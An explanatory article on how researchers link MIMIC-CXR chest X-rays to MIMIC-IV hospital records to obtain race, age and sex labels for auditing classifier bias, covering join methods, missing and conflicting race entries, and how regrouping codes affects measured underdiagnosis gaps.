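# MIMIC-CXR and MIMIC-IV as a source of demographic labels for auditing chest X-ray models for bias

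## What the two databases are and what a bias audit measures

MIMIC-CXR and MIMIC-IV are research databases from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. MIMIC-IV contains de-identified hospital records, which include each patient's age and, for many patients, race. Researchers use the X-rays to train and test software that reads chest images. Some also want to know whether that software makes more mistakes on Black patients than on white patients, or on young patients than on old ones. They need MIMIC-IV for this because MIMIC-CXR doesn't include race or age.

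### What a chest X-ray classifier does

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that scores an image for each item on a fixed list of findings, and a cut-off turns each score into a yes or a no. The usual list for MIMIC-CXR has 14 items. Thirteen are things a radiologist might mention, such as pneumonia, a fracture or a support device like a pacemaker. The other, No Finding, marks an X-ray whose report mentions none of the listed abnormalities.

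The program learns from images that already have disease labels, which other software has usually extracted from the radiologist's report. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained a 121-layer neural network this way on 298,137 MIMIC-CXR images and tested it on 36,421 images from other patients.

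Some newer models are trained without disease labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited one of them, CheXzero, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. CheXzero learned from X-rays paired with the text of their reports. To test for pneumonia, the user has the program compare an image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and takes the closer match. The result is again a yes or no for each finding, so an auditor can count the model's errors in the same way.

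Developers normally report performance for the whole test set. White patients account for about two thirds of the MIMIC-CXR images with a known race, so an overall figure mostly reflects how well the model does on White patients. A model could do much worse on a smaller group with little change in the overall figure.

The difference matters most in triage, where a hospital would use the model to decide whom a doctor sees first. A sick patient whom the model marks as healthy drops down the queue. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that this error can be worse than a wrong diagnosis, because a patient with a wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician, who can use symptoms and other tests to correct it.

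### The X-rays: MIMIC-CXR

MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 images from 227,835 studies. A study is one examination, usually a frontal and a side view, with a single report. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) reports 65,379 patients, while the MIMIC documentation site gives 64,588. The patients have nearly six images each on average, and all had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. A team from the hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the database with funding from the US National Institutes of Health and Philips Healthcare.

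The current version of MIMIC-CXR is 2.1.0, released in July 2024. It adds a file of de-identified codes for the doctors who ordered and read each study, according to the release notes in *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024). The notes list no change to the images, so results from version 2.0.0 remain comparable. The documentation site still lists 2.0.0 as the current version. A companion release, MIMIC-CXR-JPG, has the same images in a smaller file format and includes the 14 disease labels.

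The image release has no column for race or age. Johnson, Lungren and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, describe ten columns of information about each image:

- an identifier for the image file
- the type of examination, as free text and as a coded description
- the view, also in two versions
- the height and width in pixels
- the date, which the makers shifted into the future, and the time of day
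- whether the patient was upright or lying down

The radiologists' reports do not make up for the missing demographic data. Before release, the database's creators removed the header with the patient's details from every report and blanked out identifying text in the rest. A sample report on the documentation site describes a "year old woman" with her age blanked out. A reader can sometimes learn a patient's sex from such a phrase, but not the age.

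Every race audit on MIMIC-CXR depends on a second database, MIMIC-IV. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took race and insurance type from it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used it for race and the other attributes they studied in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Of the six public X-ray collections in that 2024 study, only MIMIC-CXR and Stanford's CheXpert have race information, and CheXpert's also comes as a separate download.

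### The hospital records: MIMIC-IV

MIMIC-IV is much larger than the X-ray collection. Version 3.1 covers 364,627 patients who came to the hospital's emergency department or one of its intensive care units between 2008 and 2022. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) report in *MIMIC-IV* that 223,452 of them stayed in the hospital at least once. The other 141,175 were only in the emergency department.

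The two MIMIC-IV tables that matter most for an audit are patients, which has one row per person and supplies age and sex, and admissions, which has one row per hospital stay and supplies race and insurance. Emergency visits are in a linked database, MIMIC-IV-ED, which has its own race and gender fields. All of these databases identify a patient by the same random number, the subject_id, so an auditor can link an X-ray to the patient's race.

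MIMIC-IV contains the hospital's tables, reorganized and with identifying details removed. The data were not cleaned, so that the database would reflect real clinical records. An auditor who takes race from it therefore gets the hospital's own entry, including any mistakes.

Version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV came out in October 2024 and was still listed as current in November 2026 on the front page of PhysioNet (2026), the MIT-based repository that distributes both databases. It fixed small errors in version 3.0, released three months earlier. Version 3.0 made larger changes, adding the stays from 2020 to 2022 and splitting the insurance column into more categories. Two audits of the same X-rays can therefore have different group labels if they used different versions of MIMIC-IV, so careful auditors report which version they used.

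### Who can use the data

Both databases are free, but researchers must register with PhysioNet, complete a course on research with human subjects, pass a credentialing check that includes a reference, and sign a data use agreement for each database. The MIMIC-CXR agreement forbids sharing the data or trying to re-identify anyone, and requires authors to release the code behind any publication.

In June 2026, PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned applicants of significant delays in credentialing after staff changes. Downloading became easier in November, when PhysioNet released a command-line tool that fetches a named version of a database.

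Because of the ban on sharing, an audit team cannot post its table of X-rays with race attached. It can publish its code, or submit the table to PhysioNet for release under the same agreement as the source data. PhysioNet published one such table, MIMIC-CXR-DB by Turki, Ismaila and colleagues, in October 2026. It links 146,333 chest X-rays to hospital admissions. Teams that do not use a ready-made table have to rebuild the link themselves, and small differences in how they do it can affect their results.

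### From counts to error rates

A sensitive attribute is a patient characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that an audit uses to divide the test data. A subgroup is all the patients who share one value of that attribute, such as those whose recorded race is Black. Audits also include intersectional subgroups, such as Black women, which combine two attributes.

Within each subgroup the auditor compares the model's output with the disease label. Take an invented set of 1,000 X-rays and the finding pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs:

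| | Model output: effusion | Model output: no effusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label: effusion** | 160 true positives | 40 false negatives | 200 |
| **Label: no effusion** | 80 false positives | 720 true negatives | 800 |

The error rates come from the rows:

- The **true positive rate** is the share of X-rays with the finding that the model catches: 160 of 200, or 80%.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of X-rays with the finding that the model misses: 40 of 200, or 20%. It is always 100% minus the true positive rate.
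- The **false positive rate** is the share of X-rays without the finding that the model flags anyway: 80 of 800, or 10%.

The dangerous mistake is a false negative for a disease label such as effusion, but a false positive for No Finding. No Finding labels the absence of disease, so a "positive" is an X-ray with nothing wrong on it. A false positive occurs when the model labels an X-ray No Finding despite a recorded abnormality, and so misses an illness.

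Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call the false positive rate of No Finding the underdiagnosis rate. For a subgroup *s* they write it as

FPR(*s*) = P(Ŷ = 1 | *s*, Y = 0)

where Y is the No Finding label from the report and Ŷ is the model's output. The formula reads: among X-rays from subgroup *s* that have a recorded abnormality (Y = 0), how often does the model output No Finding (Ŷ = 1)?

The fairness gap is the difference between two subgroups in an error rate or another performance measure. In the 2024 study, Yang and colleagues use the false positive rate for No Finding and the false negative rate for every disease, so the gap always concerns missed illness. They compare white with Black patients, and patients aged 80 and over with those aged 18 to 40. In the fairness literature, equal opportunity means that the chosen error rate is the same in both groups, and equalized odds means that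 both the false positive and false negative rates match.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor runs the same model on 1,000 X-rays from each of two groups. The numbers are again invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a recorded abnormality | 600 | 400 |
| Missed: model output is No Finding | 90 | 100 |
| X-rays without a recorded abnormality | 400 | 600 |
| False alarms: model output is not No Finding | 100 | 90 |
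| **Underdiagnosis rate** | 90 / 600 = **15%** | 100 / 400 = **25%** |

The fairness gap is 10 percentage points. The model is considerably more likely to miss a sick patient in group B than one in group A.

Cruder measures would hide this gap. The model makes 190 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is 81% in both. The number of missed X-rays is also close, at 90 and 100. The gap appears only when the auditor divides the number of missed X-rays by the number of X-rays that have an abnormality, which is smaller in group B. Pooling the groups would give an underdiagnosis rate of 19%, which would not show the rate for either group.

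The false alarm rate is 100 of 400, or 25%, in group A and 90 of 600, or 15%, in group B, so the group with more missed illness has fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues use this comparison to distinguish two problems. If a model is simply less reliable for a group, both error rates should be higher for that group. If it misses more illness but raises fewer false alarms, it is leaning towards "healthy" for that group. They found this second pattern in MIMIC-CXR.

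A different measure can reverse which group looks worse off. The false discovery rate is the share of patients with a No Finding output who are actually ill, which is what a doctor who receives that result would want to know. It is 90 out of 390, or 23%, in group A and 100 out of 610, or 16%, in group B. Group A now looks worse off because group B has fewer sick people to begin with. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. The false discovery rate was lower for women than for men and lower for younger than for older patients, although women and the youngest patients had the higher underdiagnosis rates.

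When illness is more common in one group than in another, only a perfect classifier can have equal false positive, false negative and false discovery rates in both. An auditor therefore has to decide which error matters most for the intended use. For triage, there is a strong case for the underdiagnosis rate, because it measures how often the model labels sick people as healthy.

### Where the group label comes in

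In the audit by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, the model received only images in training and testing. The researchers used race only to group the outputs once they were final. An error in a patient's recorded race would therefore not have changed any output, but it would have put that patient's X-rays, and any mistakes the model made on them, in the wrong group.

A published gap in error rates depends on several steps. A patient has an X-ray at the hospital, which keeps a record with an entry for race. The auditor joins that record to the X-ray through the subject_id, turns the race entry into a group label, calculates the error rate for each group, and subtracts one rate from the other.

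## How an X-ray is joined to a patient's record, and who is left out

An auditor starts with an image file and must find out which patient it belongs to. MIMIC-CXR includes a list of each image's study number and the patient's subject_id. The auditor can use the subject_id to look the patient up in MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-IV-ED. But about one patient in five has no race entry in the main hospital records, and about one in twenty has no record at all in current versions.

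### The join, step by step

| Step | Table | Matched on | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to patient | MIMIC-CXR record list | image identifier | study_id and subject_id |
| Age and sex | patients (MIMIC-IV) | subject_id | one row per patient |
| Race and insurance | admissions (MIMIC-IV) | subject_id | one row per hospital stay |
| Race from emergency visits | edstays (MIMIC-IV-ED) | subject_id | one row per emergency visit |
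| The stay an X-ray belongs to | admissions or edstays | subject_id, then date and time | a single stay |

The sample patient on the MIMIC documentation site, number 10000032, has four studies. Three of them have two images and the fourth has one. All seven images share a subject_id, so they all get the same race and sex.

The patients table is easy to use, but the admissions table needs more care. Patients in it have 2.4 hospital stays on average, and staff record race again at each stay. If an auditor simply merges the X-rays with this table, an X-ray from a patient with three stays becomes three rows, and any mistake the model made on that X-ray counts three times.

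The auditor therefore has to reduce each patient's entries to one value first, and there is no standard rule for doing so. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) uses the value that appears most often across a patient's stays. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the value from the earliest stay.

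### Aligning the dates

An auditor who wants only a patient's race can work without dates. Dates matter when the auditor needs to know which stay an X-ray belongs to, for example because two of the patient's stays have different race entries.

Before release, the databases' creators moved all dates to between 2100 and 2200. They drew one random shift, in whole days, for each patient and applied it to that patient's records in every MIMIC database. This preserves the time of day and the time between any two events in a patient's history. In an example from Johnson and colleagues' notes on MIMIC-IV, a patient enters the hospital on January 1, 2105 and leaves on January 3, so an X-ray dated January 2 comes from that stay.

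Dates from different patients are not comparable, so two patients' X-rays dated 2130 may have been taken years apart. MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year window for each patient's true dates, such as 2011 to 2013. The date shift also removes the season and the day of the week, so an auditor can't check whether a model does worse in flu season or on weekends.

Matching by date keeps far fewer images than matching by patient. *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2024) kept only X-rays taken between a patient's arrival in the emergency department and departure from it, which left 46,106 patients and 154,767 images, or 41% of MIMIC-CXR. Much of that loss is expected, since X-rays taken on a hospital ward fall outside any emergency visit. An audit that matches on subject_id alone keeps the ward X-rays, but the race entry may then come from a different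 visit, possibly years later.

### Which patients are in MIMIC-CXR

Johnson and colleagues chose the X-rays for MIMIC-CXR in two stages. They first searched the hospital's system for chest X-rays taken in the emergency department from 2011 to 2016, and kept only the patients' identifiers. They then collected every chest X-ray that these patients had at the hospital in the same years. For example, if a patient was X-rayed in the emergency department in 2012 and in intensive care in 2015, the database includes the X-rays from both visits.

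The MIMIC documentation describes a broader first stage that includes everyone who came to the emergency department. Under that rule, the database would include a person who came in with a broken wrist and had a first chest X-ray at a clinic a year later. The original data paper and the 2024 release notes by Johnson and colleagues both describe the narrower search. Their description is probably right, because both accounts come from the people who ran the search.

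Under the narrower rule, MIMIC-CXR leaves out people who had chest X-rays at the hospital but never in its emergency department, such as patients sent by their own doctor and patients who came in for planned surgery.

The second stage also gives more weight to people who had many X-rays. A patient with a long illness may contribute dozens of images, while someone who came in once with a cough contributes two. A group's share of images can therefore differ from its share of patients. Women are 52.3% of the patients whose sex Fan and colleagues could look up, but 47.8% of the images in the audit by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are of women.

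### One hospital, six years

Audits on MIMIC-CXR measure fairness gaps among people who used one teaching hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2016, before COVID-19. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in places where racial identity or health insurance works differently.

Even within the United States, results can vary a lot between hospitals. In the data for *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), 39.7% of MIMIC-CXR images have the No Finding label, compared with 10.0% in Stanford's CheXpert. Some of that difference may come from how radiologists write their reports and how software extracts labels from them, but the gap is still large enough that an auditor shouldn't assume a model's error rates in Boston apply elsewhere.

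Lotfinia and colleagues compared race groups at the same two hospitals, using 117 models that each detect one finding. At one hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly between race groups in 107 models, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, it differed significantly in 54 models, by a median of 6. Data from only one hospital would have given an auditor a poor estimate of the differences at the other.

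A hospital's location also limits which groups an auditor can study. In the test data for that comparison, MIMIC-CXR had 1,567 Black patients but only 325 Asian patients, while CheXpert had 515 Black patients and 1,082 Asian patients. Error rates estimated from the Boston data are therefore much less certain for Asian patients than for Black patients.

### Why some patients have no recorded race

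Most audits take race from the admissions table, which includes only people the hospital admitted at least once. According to MIMIC's *The edstays table*, 241,632 of 425,087 emergency visits (57%) ended with the patient going home, and these visits do not add a row to the admissions table. The table therefore has no race for the 141,175 people who were only ever in the emergency department, or 39% of everyone in MIMIC-IV.

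As a result, early audits lacked demographic data for many images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had no race label for about 100,000 of their 371,858 images, or 27%. They write that the hospital collected race and insurance type only for patients in intensive care, but also that the images without race belong to patients who were only in the emergency department. These statements conflict, because many patients go from the emergency department to an ordinary ward and never need intensive care.

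MIMIC's table documentation supports the second statement. The admissions table covers all hospital stays in the database and has a column for race. The nine admission types include planned stays, same-day surgery and short stays for observation. A patient on an ordinary ward therefore has a row where race can be recorded.

The counts also make it very unlikely that the hospital recorded race only in intensive care. Johnson and colleagues report that 65,366 of the 223,452 people with a hospital stay in MIMIC-IV had an intensive care stay. Fan and colleagues found a race entry for 47,855 MIMIC-CXR patients. If the hospital had recorded race only in intensive care, those patients would make up almost three quarters of everyone it treated there from 2008 to 2022, and all of them would also need to have had an emergency X-ray within a six-year period.

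Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used an earlier release, but this probably makes no difference. Version 2.0, from June 2022, already had 454,324 hospital stays and 76,943 intensive care stays.

Fan and colleagues give the clearest count of who is missing. They tried to match 60,547 MIMIC-CXR patients to MIMIC-IV, and found sex and age for 94.6% but race for only 79.0%. They attribute the shortfall to identifiers with no match in the clinical records. Their numbers point to two separate causes:

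- 3,277 patients, or 5%, have no sex, age or race. They seem to be absent from MIMIC-IV altogether.
- 9,415 patients, or 16%, have a sex and an age but no race. They are in the patients table but not in the admissions table, as one would expect of people who only visited the emergency department.

### What the emergency records add

MIMIC-IV-ED can supply race for most of the people in the second group. It has a race field for every emergency visit, including those after which the patient went home. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (*MIMIC-IV-ED*, 2023) describe the MIMIC-CXR patients as a subset of the patients in the emergency database.

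*Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) reports that 61,856 of the 65,379 patients in MIMIC-CXR (94.6%) are also in MIMIC-IV. Adding the emergency records could raise the share of patients with a race entry from about 79% to at most 95%. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the race field can be blank.

The first audits could not take race from MIMIC-IV-ED, which gained its race column in version 2.0, in May 2022, after Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had published their results. Some newer studies still don't use it. Fan and colleagues took race from hospital admissions alone. Lotfinia and colleagues did the same, and left patients without a race entry out of their race comparisons.

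### Whether the missing patients change the result

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues assumed that the images represented each hospital's patients in those years, because the X-ray collections were very large and their published descriptions mentioned no exclusion criteria. They therefore did not expect selection bias, which arises when the people in a dataset differ systematically from the people it is meant to represent.

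Johnson and colleagues, who created MIMIC-IV, warn that linking the databases can introduce sampling bias. They use MIMIC-CXR as their example because it is limited to emergency patients from 2011 to 2016. Fan and colleagues also note that the patients they could not match may differ systematically from the rest.

The warning is more convincing than the assumption. Requiring patients to have had an emergency X-ray is a selection rule, even if no one lists it as an exclusion. The patients with no recorded race are also likely to be healthier on average than the rest, since doctors sent them home and the hospital never admitted them at any other time. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained their model on all the images but could compare race groups only among patients whose race was recorded. Their race results therefore mostly describe people who were ill enough to be admitted at some point,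 while a triage tool would have to work for everyone who comes in.

This could hide a fairness gap. Suppose a model misses 10% of abnormal X-rays from admitted patients and 30% of those from patients who went home, because their abnormalities are harder to see. These rates are the same for race groups A and B, but a larger share of group B went home.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, admitted patients | 80 of 800 | 50 of 500 |
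| Missed, patients who went home | 60 of 200 | 150 of 500 |
| **Underdiagnosis rate, admitted patients only** | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Underdiagnosis rate, all patients** | **14%** | **20%** |

An auditor who takes race from the admissions table sees only admitted patients and finds no gap, although the gap among all patients is 6 percentage points. With different numbers, the same omission could make a gap look larger than it is. An auditor can check for this by filling in the missing race entries from MIMIC-IV-ED and calculating the gap with and without the patients who were never admitted.

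### Patients withheld from newer versions

The emergency records cannot supply demographics for the 5% of patients with no recorded sex, age or race. These patients are probably missing because Johnson and colleagues removed 15,748 of 315,460 patients (5.0%) from version 2.1 of MIMIC-IV in November 2022 to keep as a private test set. In January 2023, they similarly removed 22,625 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV-ED. They removed no images from MIMIC-CXR, so it should still contain the withheld patients' X-rays, with no hospital record to link them to.

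Patient counts in published studies fit this explanation:

| Source | Date | Patients | Share of 65,379 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues | December 2021 | 65,079 | 99.5% |
| *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* | March 2022 | 65,152 | 99.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, CheXzero audit | February 2024 (preprint) | 61,927 | 94.7% |
| *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* | November 2025 | 61,856 | 94.6% |

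The two studies from before the change include almost every patient, and the two later ones are missing about 5%. The CheXzero audit includes 3,225 fewer patients than the March 2022 study, close to the drop of about 3,250 expected if the withheld patients were spread evenly across the databases.

The explanation that the withheld patients are the cause is inferred and is not stated in any of these sources. Yang and colleagues excluded images with missing sex, age or race, which could be another explanation, but this rule probably removed the withheld patients. The 5% loss is much closer to the share of patients without sex or age than to the roughly 21% without race in the admissions table, going by the count from Fan and colleagues. Patients without sex or age have no row in the patients table, and neither do patients whom the database's creators withhold.

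The original data paper's count of 65,379 MIMIC-CXR patients is more likely to be correct than the documentation site's 64,588, because two of the studies include more people than that.

The withholding probably does little to bias a fairness gap. Version 2.1 lost 5.0% of patients, 5.1% of hospital stays and 4.9% of intensive care stays, which is what a random draw would produce. But the withholding does make older audits harder to repeat, because a team that reruns the 2021 audit with a current version of MIMIC-IV can't get race labels from it for about one in twenty of the original patients. Version 2.2 also changed which patients are withheld, so it covers a slightly different group from version 2.1.

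Newer versions of MIMIC-IV can also add race labels, because version 3.0 includes later hospital stays. For example, a patient might have had an emergency X-ray in 2014, gone home, and first stayed in the hospital in 2021. The admissions table has no race for this patient in version 2.2 but may have one in version 3.0. If it does, an audit using version 3.0 would include the 2014 X-ray in its race comparison.

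## What the race field contains and how audits regroup it

MIMIC-IV has one race entry for each hospital stay, taken from the hospital's admission, discharge and transfer system, the software that tracks patients from arrival to departure. The entry is one of 33 codes, which mix race, ethnicity and national origin. An auditor usually picks one code per patient and sorts the codes into a few groups, and both choices can change the measured fairness gap.

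### The 33 codes

Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* gives the number of patients with each code in version 3.1. It covers the 223,452 patients with at least one hospital stay and counts each once. Its table sorts the codes mostly by the broad group in their names.

| Broad group | Codes | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White, Other European, Russian, Eastern European, Brazilian | 148,345 | 66.4% |
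| Black | Black/African American, Cape Verdean, Caribbean Island, African | 28,863 | 12.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | a general code, Puerto Rican, Dominican, Guatemalan and seven more | 12,387 | 5.5% |
| Asian | Asian, Chinese, South East Asian, Asian Indian, Korean | 9,752 | 4.4% |
| Smaller categories | Portuguese, American Indian/Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian/Pacific Islander, Multiple Race/Ethnicity | 1,696 | 0.8% |
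| Other | Other | 9,391 | 4.2% |
| No answer | Unknown, Unable to Obtain, Patient Declined to Answer | 13,018 | 5.8% |

The field doesn't record Hispanic ethnicity separately from race. A Hispanic person can be of any race, but each MIMIC patient has only one code per stay. A Black patient from the Dominican Republic might therefore be recorded as either Black or Dominican. An audit that compares Black and White patients will probably leave this person out if the code is Dominican.

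Some codes have no obvious group. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) counts Portuguese patients as White, following census guidelines, but Brown University's condensed list puts them with Hispanic patients. Middle Eastern patients have no code, although 303 patients have Arabic as their primary language and 166 have Persian. These patients could be under White, Other or Unknown.

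The hospital's own list may have more than 33 categories. According to MIMIC's documentation of the emergency records, the database's creators merged very small groups into broader categories. The detailed codes for emergency visits had only recently become available when Movva and colleagues wrote in 2023, so the first X-ray audits probably used a shorter list.

### Whether patients chose the code themselves

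Audits often call the race entries self-reported. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* uses this term for race taken from MIMIC-IV. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) uses it for race data from emergency visits at a single US medical center.

MIMIC's documentation defines only one of its two race fields, the one in the emergency records, as "the patient's self-reported race". Most X-ray audits, however, take race from the admissions table. The documentation for that table names the source system and notes that entries may change from stay to stay, but it doesn't specify who supplied the information.

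The database's creators told Movva and colleagues that the hospital collects race mainly when patients register, and that they knew of no change in the procedure over time. This makes self-report plausible for the admissions table too, and a code for patients who declined to answer suggests that staff do ask. But a relative might answer for someone who arrives unconscious, or a clerk might copy an old entry or guess, so "recorded race" is a safer term than "self-reported race."

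Barlas (2025) criticizes the documentation more broadly in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, a paper presented at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Barlas read four descriptions of MIMIC-IV by its creators: the documentation site, the data article, the PhysioNet page and a page on their laboratory's website. For each text, Barlas established what it literally states about the data, then asked what history and assumptions lie behind it and whom it leaves out.

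Barlas found that the documentation calls the same column "race" in one place and "ethnicity" in another. The only other description of the column is a warning that entries may change. Barlas also objects that the documentation doesn't list the possible values of each variable, and recommends that dataset creators ask the hospital how it collected demographic data and publish the answer.

The paper covers the hospital, intensive care and clinical notes data but not the emergency records, so it misses the documentation's only mention of self-report. Barlas also worked only from documents, while Movva and colleagues got part of the answer by asking the database's creators. The criticism is still fair for the admissions table. The creators' reply is in the appendix of someone else's paper, where few users of the database will look.

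### Patients with conflicting entries

A patient with several stays can have several race codes. On the public forum for MIMIC's shared code, one user posted the entries of a patient recorded as White, Asian, Other and Multiple Race/Ethnicity. The entries cover at least ten stays, and each code appears at two or more of them, so a single typing error can't explain the differences.

The documentation for MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital, already notes that demographic entries occasionally change between stays. It describes this as reasonable for marital status and religion but "less reasonable" for ethnicity.

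Some changes in a patient's recorded race may be accurate. People with parents of different races may answer differently on different days, and Movva and colleagues point out that self-identified race can vary with time, place and context. Other conflicts may come from how the database was built. The hospital sometimes has two record numbers for one person, and Johnson and colleagues merged such records, using improved rules from version 2.0 onward. If they merged two people's records by mistake, one subject_id would have both people's races.

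MIMIC's documentation doesn't give the number of patients affected. In Michigan, the recorded race or ethnicity of 1.7% of adults who went to the same emergency department at least twice changed between visits, according to the University of Michigan's *Same ER. Same patient. Different visit. Different race and ethnicity?* The share in MIMIC could be higher or lower, since it depends on how often patients return and how carefully staff register them.

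In Brown University's figures, the detailed codes for White patients add up to 148,345, but the condensed list has only 147,029, although both lists cover the same 223,452 people. The two lists probably resolve conflicting entries differently. If so, the choice of rule changes the size of the White group by about 1,300 patients, which is less than 1% of that group but would be more than a tenth of the Asian group.

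### Choosing one entry

Suppose a patient has six stays with these entries, in order of date: Unable to Obtain, Asian, White, Asian - Chinese, Asian - South East Asian, White. These codes all appear in the race field.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| First entry | Unable to Obtain |
| First entry that is an answer | Asian |
| Last entry | White |
| Most frequent code | White (2 of 6) |
| Most frequent broad group | Asian (3 of 6) |
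| Exclude patients with conflicting entries | not in the audit |

Each rule has a weakness:

- **First entry.** This rule is stable, because a new MIMIC release that adds later stays doesn't change the result. But it relies on a single registration, which may have happened in an emergency. The auditor also has to sort the stays by date, because their identification numbers are random.
- **Last entry.** Staff may have corrected an earlier mistake by then. A new release can change the result, however.
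- **Most frequent entry.** One wrong entry is outvoted if the patient has enough stays. The result can depend on whether the auditor counts the detailed codes or the broad groups, and ties need a further rule.
- **Exclusion.** This avoids a doubtful choice, but it removes the wrong patients at random only if everyone has the same number of stays. Someone with ten stays has more chances of a conflict than someone with two, so exclusion mostly removes people who are often ill, and who probably have many X-rays.

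An auditor could also use the entry from the stay in which the X-ray was taken. The same patient's X-rays might then fall into different race groups.

When a patient's race entries conflict, the best default is probably to use the most frequent broad group, ignoring the no-answer codes. This rule uses all the evidence and doesn't treat Asian and Asian - Chinese as a disagreement. Since no rule is clearly correct, an auditor should also calculate the gap with a second rule. If the gap changes much, the conflicting entries matter and the audit should report both results.

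### From 33 codes to a few groups

Published audits group the race codes differently. CheXclusion, a 2020 audit by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, used six groups. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* used White, Black and Other. Some 2026 work compares only Asian, Black and White patients.

*Chest X-ray segmentation images based on MIMIC-CXR*, a dataset of lung outlines, divides its 1,141 patients into four groups: 148 White, 382 Black, 411 Hispanic and 200 Asian. It has no patients in an Other or Unknown group. White patients make up 13% of the dataset, compared with about two thirds of the hospital's admitted patients, so it doesn't reflect the racial mix of MIMIC-IV.

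The table shows what happens to six codes if an auditor follows the broad group in each name.

| Code | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian | White, Black, Other | Asian, Black, White |
|---|---|---|---|
| White - Brazilian | White | White | White |
| Black/Cape Verdean | Black | Black | Black |
| Hispanic/Latino - Dominican | Hispanic | Other | left out |
| Asian - Korean | Asian | Other | Asian |
| Other | left out | Other | left out |
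| Unknown | left out | Other or left out | left out |

Combining codes into larger groups makes error-rate estimates more precise, but a combined group may not correspond to any real population. An underdiagnosis rate for "Other" averages over Korean, Dominican and Native American patients, and possibly patients with no recorded race. A model could do badly on one of these groups and well on another while the average looked normal.

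The racial makeup of the "Other" group also varies by hospital. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Other covers 23.7% of the images from Boston but 38.2% of those from Stanford, where Asian patients are more common. If a model has a larger gap for Other at one hospital, this difference in makeup may be the reason.

An auditor's code might look for the exact entries "White" and "Black/African American" and put everything else in Other. By Brown University's counts, this would misplace 19% of Black patients (the 5,459 with Cape Verdean, Caribbean or African codes) and 7% of White patients. Code written for an older, shorter list of entries could make this mistake without producing an error message.

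### Who is in "Other"

Two tables in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* help show who can end up in such a group. One covers all 376,206 MIMIC-CXR images in the study, and the other covers 42,877 X-rays taken during hospital stays.

| | Share of all images | No Finding, all images | Share of hospital-stay images | No Finding, hospital-stay images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60.7% | 34.6% | 66.6% | 28.7% |
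| Black | 15.6% | 44.3% | 15.9% | 35.5% |
| Other | 23.7% | 49.9% | 17.6% | 30.2% |

Among all images, the Other group looks the healthiest, since half of its X-rays have the No Finding label. Among hospital stays, it looks much like the White group. People who stay in a hospital are sicker, so the No Finding share falls for every group, but it falls by 20 percentage points for Other, compared with 6 for White patients and 9 for Black patients.

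The researchers probably put patients with no race entry into Other, the obvious choice of the three groups. The groups add up to 100% of the images, with no row for unknown race. Yet the study includes nearly everyone in MIMIC-CXR, and by Fan and colleagues' count, about one in six of those patients has no race in the admissions table. The emergency records had no race column yet, so they could not have filled the gaps.

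The size of the Other group fits this explanation. If Other were as large relative to the White and Black groups as it is among hospital stays, it would make up about 16% of images. Its actual share is 7.5 percentage points higher, a difference of about 28,000 images. That is nearly three images for each of the roughly 10,000 patients who were never admitted, a plausible number for people who had one examination and went home.

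There are two reasons for caution. First, Asian and Hispanic patients may be more likely than others to go home from the emergency department, which would also make the Other group larger and healthier among all images. Second, the 2021 audit by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had about 100,000 images without a race label, more than the 89,000 in this Other group, so some of those images must have had a race label in the 2022 study. The two teams may have used different releases of MIMIC-IV, or the 2021 team may have treated Unknown as missing.

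If Other does include these patients, the gap between Black and White patients isn't affected, because neither group contains them. Comparisons with Other are affected. Take an invented case in which the underdiagnosis rate for White patients is 20%:

| Patients in Other | X-rays with an abnormality | Missed | Underdiagnosis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race recorded | 850 | 170 | 20% |
| No race entry | 150 | 60 | 40% |
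| **All of Other** | **1,000** | **230** | **23%** |

The model misses the same share of illness in patients with a recorded race as in White patients. An auditor would still report a gap of 3 percentage points, because the patients whose race is unknown have abnormalities that are harder to see. The auditor might then wrongly conclude that the model is worse for Asian and Hispanic patients.

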